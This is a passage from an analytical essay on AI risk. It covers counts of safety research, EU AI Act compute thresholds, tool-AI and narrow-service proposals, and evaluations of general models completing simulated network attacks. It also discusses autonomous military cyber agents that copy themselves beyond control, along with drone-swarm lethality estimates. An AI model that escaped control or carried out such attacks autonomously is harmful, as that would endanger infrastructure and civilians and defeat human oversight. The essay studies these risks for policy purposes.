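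That is a fair description of the literature they searched, but their method made this result more likely. A search for "robust" will find many ordinary statistics papers, and the review leaves out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers in the smaller field do much of their writing. The review also undercounts work on narrow systems, because it excluded papers whose lessons applied to only one use. The search ended before most of the recent growth in research on language models.

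Newer counts cover that growth. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major conferences by title and abstract. Silva counted work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems as safety, and put the reliability of narrow systems in a separate class. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* is a similar study of the three largest machine learning conferences. More broadly, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University tracks safety articles worldwide. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 in all.

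| Count | Coverage | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Worldwide, 2019–2024, broad definition | About 56,000 | Not given |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mostly peer-reviewed, to November 2023 | 383 after screening | Not given |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025, highly capable systems only | 2,182 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |

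Research on the safety of highly capable systems has grown quickly, but little of it is explicitly about catastrophe. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 72% are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 (1.3%) are mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, including one on biological risk.

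The figure of 28 probably understates interest in catastrophe. Each paper received only one main topic, so a researcher who studies interpretability out of fear of a hostile AGI counts only under interpretability. The labels are also imperfect. When papers were checked for whether they were mainly about safety or ethics, a second model's labels matched the first's in 85% of cases, and much of that agreement could be due to chance. Silva was also arguing that AI safety ignores harm to Black people, although the low count of catastrophe papers was a surprise and not part of that argument.

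The counts suggest that machine learning conferences have moved strongly toward research on current general-purpose models and only slightly toward explicit study of how AGI might end humanity. They are less informative about narrow dangers, because specialists in arms control or biosecurity mostly publish elsewhere. A topic could be almost absent from these conferences and still have a large literature.

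### Official reports and the law

Governments' main joint assessment of AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, covers only general-purpose systems, and only their "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of what AI can do. Its expert panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2025 edition also discussed bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope after consultation, partly so that the report would complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel.

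The report's chapters on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. No chapter is devoted to military use, and a program that only recognises targets for a missile is outside the report's scope anyway because it is not general-purpose. That scope grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which emphasised frontier systems. Leaving out narrow military systems is therefore not a finding that they are less dangerous.

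European law also treats generality as a reason for extra duties. The definition accompanying *Article 51* of the *EU AI Act* requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality". A company that provides any such model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

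Since nobody can measure generality directly, officials use the amount of computation in training as a substitute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, the law presumes systemic risk, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. *CHAPTER V*, an edition of the Act's text by the law firm Hannes Snellman, states that thresholds should be strong predictors of generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

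Training computation is a reasonable guide to how broadly capable a language model is, but a poor guide to how dangerous a specialised model might be. Evo 2 generates genetic sequences rather than language, so it appears to fall outside the Commission's guideline, even though Bengio and colleagues classify it as general-purpose. The Act also regulates narrow systems according to their use, for example in sorting job applications. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether narrow or general, so the Act puts no duties on a purely military targeting system. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate negotiations.

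### Whether AGI distracts from present harms

Some critics think the attention to AGI is itself harmful. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, has made the objection at greater length. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks deserve attention but reject AGI as the sole focus for four main reasons.

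They argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable present a political choice as a fact of nature. Those people then ask how to align a superintelligence, when they could ask whether anyone should build one and under what constraints.

They also object to the way some advocates of long-term thinking multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it affects. By this method, if a trillion people could live in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives, and few projects that help people today score as high. But the probabilities are opinions about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that the method also favours dangers with short, simple causes. For example, violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might fail to cooperate against a later threat.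 They consider this longer route to collapse about as plausible, but admit that showing a bias against such routes would take more research.

Their third complaint is that making extinction the priority seems neutral, because almost everyone opposes extinction, but pushes aside moral views based on rights and dignity, which are hard to quantify.

The last reason is commercial. AI companies lose little by worrying about superintelligence, because either AI stays controllable and they keep their profits, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. *AGI Hype*, an online essay whose author calls it exploratory, adds that rules aimed at AGI would leave companies free to profit from ordinary AI if AGI never arrives. One commenter replied that companies' motives for predicting AGI have no bearing on whether the prediction is true. The essay also builds into a definition the large assumption that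 narrow AI cannot be an existential danger.

The fact that an argument serves someone's interests is not evidence that it distracts anyone from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction objection into causal steps and finds each doubtful. For example, investment in AI and talk of extinction rose together, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety, but they don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

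Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential risks. Reading about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

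This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry that a frightening headline uses up. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee with one free week has to choose which issue to take up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that the experiments leave open. The experiments also could not show the effect of years of such coverage.

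Silva's figures offer a partial test of whether safety research displaces ethics research at academic conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Ethics research therefore did not shrink as safety research grew. But at the machine learning and language conferences, excluding the three that specialise in ethics, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Safety research may have taken the place of some ethics research, or other subjects may just have grown faster.

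AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from ethics conferences and half from safety research, including preprints from safety laboratories. They used a language model to rate how far each paper dealt with the other field's concerns. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantially with those concerns, and only 32 directly attacked the other field.

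Military AI has no obvious place in AI ethics or AI safety research. Silva's scheme has 20 topics for ethics papers and 19 for safety papers, ranging from copyright to the welfare of AI systems, and none is weapons or war.

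## Proposals to build only narrow systems, and why developers build general ones

Most of the safety research counted so far is about making highly capable systems safe. A few writers have asked whether anyone needs to build such systems, since more limited ones might bring most of the benefits. They disagree about which limit matters, and the best-known early proposal was to keep generality and give up only agency.

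### Tool AI

The Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to work out how to give a superhuman agent safe goals. Donors asked the charity evaluator GiveWell whether the institute deserved support. Karnofsky (2012), then GiveWell's co-executive director, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it. He put the chance that the institute's agent would lead to disaster above 90%, even if 100 experts had checked the argument for its safety. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and that nobody could test this one.

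He preferred what he called tool AI, and gave Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action best serves some aim given the available data. The tool then displays that action and its likely effects, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out.

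Karnofsky applied this to systems of any ability, including a "tool-AGI". He thought it would be safer because a program that only displays results has no goal that it could advance by deceiving the user. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but the user could look at the scores, change the settings and try again. Researchers could also use a tool-AGI to work out how to build a safe agent.

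Google Maps is a favourable example because anyone can check a route. A plan for ending a recession might have thousands of steps, and a finance minister could approve it without understanding what half of them would do. Karnofsky had also insisted that a tool was different from an "oracle", an agent that people confine to answering questions, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, classed the tool as a kind of planning oracle in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. This matters because if the danger lies in a powerful search for plans, showing a person the plan before anyone acts on it removes only part of the danger.

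Karnofsky expected AGI to take the form of a tool by default, since practically all software at the time could run as one. That forecast now looks wrong, because AI companies compete to sell agents. He also described how tools might become agents. A tool would normally work from a fixed set of data, but developers could let it gather more on its own once experience had shown that people no longer needed to review certain steps. Each such change might be reasonable, but enough of them would turn the tool into an agent.

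Some people had already objected that teams would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. This is a good answer to the institute, but it means tool AI would need enforcement as well as a good design.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a way to get everything people want from AGI without building a single system that has all the abilities. He called it Comprehensive AI Services, and it works roughly like this:

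1. Companies already supply much of their AI as services, such as translation or image recognition. A typical service takes a request, returns a result and stops.
2. Developing a service is itself a set of tasks. Someone has to interpret what the customer wants, suggest a design, train and test the system, watch how it performs and upgrade it.
3. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too, one at a time.
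4. Better development services produce better methods, which in turn improve the development services. This is a loop like Good's intelligence explosion, except that no program rewrites itself.
5. When someone wants a job done that no service covers, the development services build one that does it. The collection as a whole approaches full generality, but no single member needs to have it.

Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. One development service turns the request into a specification, asking the managers what should happen in an emergency. Other services propose designs, train the scheduler and test it for failures. People then approve the result. The finished scheduler can fill theatre slots, but it cannot redesign itself or build anything else. If the hospital later wants software to order blood supplies, it goes back to the development services.

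Drexler thinks this would be safer because developers can test a stable product before using it and can have independent systems check one another's work for faults. A system that finishes each job and stops also gains little from surviving or acquiring extra resources, so instrumental convergence is less likely to shape its behavior. Making such a system more efficient should narrow its focus further, since Drexler expects its parts to "have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is reassuring only if developers have measured the right thing, because a system can also become very efficient at a badly chosen task.

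Drexler puts much more weight on limiting a system's purpose than on limiting its knowledge. A translation service would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and he thinks this knowledge could safely be superhuman because the service would use it only to translate. Such a service could know enough to meet Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness, in which case its safety would depend entirely on its having no plans or open-ended goals.

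Drexler's model addresses the danger of a single agent with its own goals mainly by making such an agent unnecessary. Anyone able to build a self-improving AGI could use the same technology to build services first, and Drexler thinks the AGI would add little. But he expects people to build one anyway unless someone actively prevents it, because many dream of doing so. Advanced services would make an AGI easier to build, though they might also help people control it.

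Misuse remains a risk, as Drexler acknowledges, because a service that designs whatever its customer asks for can design a weapon without malfunctioning. Competition is also still a risk. If two hostile countries have the same development services, each can order better weapons and gain time by cutting human review. Drexler argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, which may be true of the decision to start a war. The argument is less convincing for the thousands of smaller decisions about testing and deployment, where a week's delay could lose a company a contract.

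### Closing the gates to AGI

Drexler described a path he thought developers might follow naturally, whereas Aguirre wants governments to block the alternative. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that they should limit AI as they have limited nuclear technology, weapons of mass destruction and the genetic engineering of humans.

Aguirre proposes that developers avoid building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, which is how he defines AGI. The *Singapore Consensus* singled out the same combination as the hardest to control. Under his proposal, developers could still build systems that lack at least one of the three, such as a superhuman model of protein structure or a general assistant that works under close supervision. Leaving one out gives people a way to keep control, because a narrow system cannot deal with obstacles outside its field, a system without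 autonomy waits for instructions, and people have a reasonable chance of outwitting a system that is no cleverer than they are.

The proposal therefore permits more than narrow AI. Aguirre would use hard global limits to hold general ability at roughly the human level, and admits that the permitted systems would still pose many risks. He would allow people to exceed these limits later, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide debate.

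Autonomy is the hardest of his three properties to control, because it can come from a short program that sends a model's output to other software, returns the result to the model and repeats. Generality and intelligence mostly come from training, which takes huge numbers of chips that a government could count. A company that has trained a general tool has done most of the work of building a general agent, and if it publishes the model, anyone can do the rest. So a limit on what developers train would probably be easier to enforce than a rule about how people use the trained models.

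### Specialisation as a route to better performance

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, recommends building specialized AI systems because they perform better. The paper proposes aiming for a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. It measures progress by how quickly the system learns something new instead of using an ever-growing checklist of skills.

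The paper argues that a system with a fixed budget does better by specialising. Its main example is that an AI that predicts protein structures should not also fold laundry. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Training on several tasks together can also do harm, because an adjustment that improves performance on one may worsen it on another.

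The theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no learnable pattern, so it gives less support than it appears to. The jobs people want done have a lot in common. Summarising a contract and answering a customer both require a grasp of ordinary language, so a system can learn much of what it needs for both at once. The paper's argument works best for pairs with little in common, such as proteins and laundry, and the paper accepts that learning one task can help with another that shares its structure.

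The paper's proposal also provides no clear safety benefit. A finished protein model would be narrow, but the system that could quickly learn to outdo people at anything, including hacking and military strategy, would not be. The paper mainly recommends against trying to make one model good at everything. Its proposal could produce Drexler's services or a system that acquires dangerous skills whenever it needs them.

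In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) argue for specialist models on safety grounds. They trained a small language model, Mini-Enedina, to analyse how beams deform under load, and deliberately left it incompetent at everything else. It has 37.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), while a general model with 175 billion is nearly 4,700 times larger. They report that every output had a valid structure, but this does not mean every answer was correct.

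They also conjecture, without proof, that for a fixed computing budget, a model's reliability multiplied by the range of subjects it covers cannot exceed some limit. At that limit, doubling the range would halve the reliability. The limit rises with the budget, so a company that can afford far more computing may get a model that is both broader and more reliable than a small specialized one.

### Why developers build general agents

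In a 2016 reply to the idea of tool AI, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act will outperform systems that only advise, partly because people are slow. For example, an agent can finish a job of 1,000 one-second steps in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the same job takes more than eight and a half hours, most of it spent waiting for approval.

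Branwen's other reason is that acting helps a system learn and think. An agent can choose which experiment to run, which document to read next and which calculation deserves more time, while a tool is limited to the data its user supplies. In software engineering, for example, a program that can run its own code finds out at once whether the code works. These advantages explain why a company that sold only advice would tend to lose customers, though they don't make agents safe.

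General systems also have a cost advantage. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) compares purpose-built and general models in policing. A purpose-built model needs labelled data and specialist engineers, whereas a new use of a general model needs little more than a written prompt. If a police force had 40 jobs to automate and each purpose-built system cost £250,000, it would need £10 million. With a general model, its staff could write 40 sets of instructions and the force would pay for usage.

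The general model costs far more to train than a beam-analysis model, but its developer can spread the cost over far more customers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If they all used the same model, a $1 billion training run would cost less than $1.50 per person.

Relins and Birks, writing about policing, see the expense of narrow systems as a safeguard. Engineers who build a face-matching program must first define a correct match, and can then measure how often the program is wrong and for whom. High costs also keep the number of systems low enough for regulators to inspect them. An officer can, in an afternoon, start using a general model to summarise witness statements, even though there may be no agreed standard for a good summary. Relins and Birks recommend pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing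 until there is better evidence that it is safe.

Skills also transfer from one task to another, as in Drexler's translation service. If knowledge of chemistry and law improves a translator, the developer has good reason to train it on every subject. Once it has paid for that training, the developer has most of what it needs to build a legal assistant and a chemistry tutor, and it would give up revenue by selling only translation.

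Drexler answers the complaint about cost by pointing out that engineers already assemble large systems from separate parts, such as a self-driving car's components for vision and planning. But connected services may begin to behave like the agent they were meant to replace, as the programs in Carlsmith's example do when they together pursue a company's long-term earnings. Drexler accepts that no sharp line separates connected services from agents, and thinks that people who deliberately build open-ended money-making systems would pose an especially hard problem. Interacting services can also fail without resembling an agent.

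### Cyberattack and defence, 2016 and 2026

Computer security allows a rough comparison between machines built for one purpose and general models. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs and repair their own copies without human help. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then competed against 14 human teams in a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

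Mayhem was narrow in the ordinary sense. It ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest and analysed programs written for that system. It could not have read a company's emails to find out which computer held the payroll. Its performance was still impressive, because it worked without guidance and was ahead of human teams for part of the contest.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With equal computing budgets, general-purpose models improved from an average of 1.7 steps (GPT-4o, released in 2024) to 9.8 (Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026). In April 2026 tests with a larger computing budget, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

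These results do not show that a general model would beat a modern version of Mayhem. The 2016 machines faced rivals that were repairing their programs as they played, whereas the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests were also nearly ten years apart, and hardware and methods improved in that time. A fair comparison would give a specialised team in 2026 the same money and computing power.

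DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, gave better evidence of what works best. Its finalists in 2025 combined language models with older programs built specifically to analyse software. Specialised tools were still useful, but often with a general model operating them.

The rise in scores matters most because dangerous abilities may come from general improvements. Anthropic said that it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for its security skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The claim is the developer's own, but it is plausible, because finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as fixing one. An attack across a network also involves reading documents, writing code and recovering from mistakes, all of which customers pay for in ordinary work.

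A policy aimed only at purpose-built cyberweapons would therefore miss one of the main sources of cyberattack capability. Limiting general models, as Aguirre proposes, would also limit what criminals could get from them, which would be useful even if superintelligence never went rogue. It would do much less to stop a military from paying for its own specialised systems.

Specialised systems still outperform general ones at some tasks. Chess engines, for example, remain far stronger than chatbots at chess. Leitão Filho and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and GraphCast, which forecasts weather, as successes of specialised design. These tasks have large amounts of structured data and a clear measure of success, and each involves only one kind of work. A computer attack requires a long series of different tasks, so a general model suits it better. A general agent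 can also run specialised programs, including biological design tools, and so combine the strengths of both.

### How far a cyberattack could go

People can do great damage with computers without using AI. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did roughly $10 billion of damage, though it never threatened the world's ability to recover. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days.

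Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI could make such attacks catastrophic without being close to superintelligent. They describe military software that plans and carries out operations against electricity, fuel and water supplies by itself. They compare a robot that escapes control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. Software, however, can copy itself onto new machines, so the other copies keep running when one is destroyed.

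They expect governments to want such weapons because threatening infrastructure is a powerful way to coerce. A smaller state that could not afford nuclear weapons might also build a system that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its leadership. Both motives could push governments to deploy the software before testing it properly.

Dubber and Lazar imagine a planning program directing several specialised modules. Many of the tools they cite rely on adapted language models, which are still general, so the scenario is not simply a catastrophe from linked narrow systems. Narrow programs can find flaws, as the machines of 2016 did, and spread, as the malicious software of 2017 did, but adapting to an unfamiliar organisation is much harder for them. When Dubber and Lazar wrote, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete system, and they considered autonomous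 planning the weakest part. The 32-step test suggests that planning has since improved, at least on undefended networks.

AI mainly adds skilled labour. Good attackers are scarce, but a government with thousands of copies of a skilled AI attacker could attack many targets at once and tailor each attack to the target's equipment. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies already report that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI to assist their operations. This is much less than running an attack from start to finish, but it increases an existing danger.

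Dubber and Lazar set the threshold for "catastrophic" below worldwide harm, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed around 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. An attack that cut off electricity and water to several large countries for months could kill far more people, because hospitals, food distribution and heating would fail together. To be existential, the attack would also have to stop the survivors from ever rebuilding. Deleting software would not do that, since people can install clean copies and operate some equipment by hand. Damaged machinery is a bigger problem, because large electrical transformers can take more than a year to replace even when the factories that make them have power.

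The same skills help defenders, who can search their own software for flaws before anyone else does. Attackers may still have the advantage for a time, because a water company with 20-year-old control equipment cannot install a repair as quickly as a model can find the fault. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping these agents away from rogue groups, researching AI defences and maintaining backups that do not rely on computers. The backups are the most dependable of these measures, because an engineer can turn a hand-operated valve even if the defenders' software has fallen behind the attackers'.

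## Autonomous weapons and drone swarms

Autonomous weapons are the standard example of a danger from narrow AI. They kill people directly, whereas cyberattacks usually do so indirectly, for example by cutting off a hospital's power. Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, so that person may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Some campaigners describe large groups of these weapons as weapons of mass destruction.

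### What the weapon has to do

An attack drone that works without a pilot needs software for up to five jobs:

- *Navigation* takes the drone to the right area. It can use satellite positioning or, where an enemy jams the signal, match camera images to a stored map.
- *Recognition* labels the objects in the camera's view, for example as a tank, a lorry or a person.
- *Selection* applies a rule to those labels, such as "attack the nearest tank inside this square".
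- *Attack* keeps the target in the centre of the picture while the drone closes in, and sets off the explosive.
- *Coordination* divides the work when several drones fly together.

None of these jobs needs general intelligence. Recognition has gained most from modern AI, and a program trained only on pictures of vehicles can do it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, points out that self-driving cars rely on very similar computer vision, so companies that improve it for consumers also improve weapons technology. Coordination can follow a simple rule. Ten drones can divide ten lorries among themselves if each one broadcasts its distance to every lorry and the closest takes it. A book chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke on military AI and global catastrophe describes a US experiment in which aircraft released 103 small drones that made decisions collectively and rearranged their own formation.

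Some autonomous weapons barely need AI. Torpedoes in the Second World War homed in on the sound of ships, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun uses radar to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. These weapons work because few other things in the sea or sky resemble their targets.

Telling a lawful target from an unlawful one is much harder. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to ordinary passengers. The ICRC also doubts that a weapon could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers. Software might need a broad understanding of people to handle all these cases well. A weapon for massacring civilians would not need that understanding, because its owner would not care about these distinctions,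 so the worst uses of autonomous weapons may be the least technically demanding.

### Evidence of use in combat

Reports about "AI drones" often confuse two kinds of weapon. With terminal guidance, a person finds the target on a video feed and marks it, then software steers the drone on its final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. With full autonomy, the software also chooses the target.

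The best-known claim of full autonomy concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. According to Maas and colleagues, a 2021 United Nations panel report on the previous year's fighting in Libya suggested that the drone had attacked fleeing soldiers fully autonomously. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not explain how it knew which mode they were in, or attribute any particular death to them, and the manufacturer said that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button. The report is evidence that such a weapon was on the battlefield, but only weak evidence that it selected its targets without an operator.

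The evidence for terminal guidance is much better. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven, which gives armies a reason to adopt the technology even if they don't trust a machine's judgement.

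Small drone swarms have also been used in combat. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. People still decided whether to attack, but the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with each other, which makes them a swarm in the technical sense.

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon to target humans directly. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV, quoted activists as saying in November that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not widely used. These accounts are compatible, since the drones could have been attacking vehicles or radars rather than people, or the activists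 could be relying on unverified reports.

The lack of confirmation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person approved its last attack, and the same model may be able to attack with or without that approval. A drone with terminal guidance already steers itself into the target, and many can recognise vehicles. Making such a drone autonomous may take little more than removing the step where a person chooses the target, although doing this without hitting friendly troops and civilians is much harder.

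### The case for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomy makes killing scalable. An army flying 10,000 remotely piloted drones at once needs about 10,000 pilots, along with people to train, feed and command them. If the drones need no pilots, a small team can launch 10,000 or a million, and the number of deaths depends on how many weapons the team can get. The "Slaughterbots" videos, released in 2017 and 2021 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, depict swarms of tiny drones killing people with small explosive charges.

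Unlike a nuclear bomb, which kills everyone near it, a drone swarm could also select its victims, such as men of fighting age, people in a certain kind of clothing or people whose faces are on a list of opponents. The software would make many mistakes, but a regime intent on genocide might tolerate them. The attack would leave buildings and farmland usable, which removes one reason a conqueror might hold back.

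Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst who has argued for classing some drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, thinks swarms could match the destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki but probably not that of most major nuclear weapons. Aguirre, whose proposals for limiting AGI would still permit many narrow systems, estimates that a comparable attack, killing 100,000 people, would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. According to Maas and colleagues, he assumes that each drone costs $100, that half of them kill one person each, and that delivery doubles the price.

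The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The small attack drones used in Ukraine typically cost several hundred dollars, and the success rate against people trying to hide might be far below 50%. The table applies Aguirre's method to less favourable values.

| Price per drone | Share that kill someone | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost for 100,000 deaths | Cost for 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
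| $100 | 50% | 200,000 | $40 million | $400 million |
| $500 | 50% | 200,000 | $200 million | $2 billion |
| $500 | 5% | 2 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |

A large state could afford even the last row, though a terrorist group could not. Estimates put the cost of a North Korean nuclear warhead at $18 million to $53 million, and the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people. Swarms would therefore not save money for a state that already has nuclear weapons. A state without them might still prefer swarms, because anyone can buy motors, batteries and cameras, while governments watch supplies of enriched uranium closely.

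### Would one drone per person fit in a hangar?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) claims that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and that someone might therefore build them quickly and in secret.

The supporting calculation assumes a drone the size of a large beetle in a box measuring 4 × 4 × 2 cm, and gives the box's volume as 16 cm³ instead of the correct 32 cm³. It allows for 10 billion drones, and the example hangar measures 76 × 180 × 19 metres, or about 260,000 m³.

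| Volume per drone | Volume of 10 billion drones | Share of the hangar |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cm³ | 160,000 m³ | 62% |
| 32 cm³ | 320,000 m³ | 123% |

With the correct volume, the hangar would not hold 10 billion drones. It would hold about 8.1 billion of the larger boxes, packed with no gaps, which is close to one for each person alive. The error therefore hardly affects the claim about storage, but storage is the easiest part of the problem.

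Energy limits what a drone of this size can do. The Black Hornet 3, a reconnaissance helicopter that several armies use, weighs 33 grams and flies for about 25 minutes at up to 6 metres per second, so it could cover at most 9 km in a straight line. It carries cameras rather than explosives. A beetle-sized weapon would probably have less range, unless batteries improved a great deal. It could save energy by landing and waiting for someone to pass, but then it would work more like a landmine than a weapon that seeks out its targets.

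Range in turn determines how many release points an attack needs. A drone that can fly 9 km can reach an area of about 250 km², so a single lorry might be enough to attack much of a city. Covering the world's roughly 130 million km² of ice-free land would take more than 500,000 release points. If each drone weighed as much as the same volume of water, 10 billion of the smaller ones would weigh 160,000 tonnes. Moving them would take more than 2,000 flights by C-17s, which are large military transport aircraft, and those flights would be much harder to hide than a full hangar.

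Production is another obstacle. The world's smartphone makers sell about 1.2 billion phones a year, so an industry of that size would need about eight years to make 10 billion drones. Diverting such an industry in secret does not seem possible.

Countermeasures would also reduce the death toll. Jamming stops drones that depend on a pilot, but not drones that work without a signal. Walls, closed windows and nets would stop many beetle-sized drones, because a charge of a few grams cannot break through much. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that attack currently has the advantage, since a swarm costs much less than protection against it. That is a serious concern for a city on the first day of an attack, but people who know about the drones can stay indoors, and the attacker has to kill everyone else before they find out.

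MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the means to do this to come from a future "technology explosion", in which AI that can replace human researchers compresses decades of progress into a few years. Better batteries and automated factories might then remove several obstacles. The drones would use narrow AI, but the scenario relies on general AI to invent and manufacture them.

### Barriers to a global catastrophe

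Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years. They conclude that drone swarms are unlikely to cause one in the near future, whether terrorists or governments use them.

Terrorists could buy drones or hack someone else's, but they would struggle to assemble hundreds of thousands unnoticed. They might instead use a few drones to spread a chemical or biological agent, and the scale of the harm would then depend on the agent. They could also attack targets whose loss would cause wider damage, such as nuclear power plants or shipping canals. Maas and colleagues note that such attacks do not seem to require autonomous weapons and doubt that they would kill a million people.

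Governments have more resources but less need for swarms. Those most able to build a huge swarm tend to have other weapons that can destroy cities, and Maas and colleagues expect them to add swarms to those weapons rather than replace them. There is also a trade-off between the number of drones and the killing power of each one. Factories might make millions of tiny drones, but these could do little beyond reconnaissance, and larger drones are harder to produce in such numbers.

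Their argument about production is out of date. They cite a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. In 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry alone planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones. These are simpler and cheaper than the aircraft in the forecast, but they kill people, and the planned purchase shows how fast a country at war can expand production. If half of them killed one person each, as in Aguirre's calculation, a single year's purchase would kill more than 2 million people.

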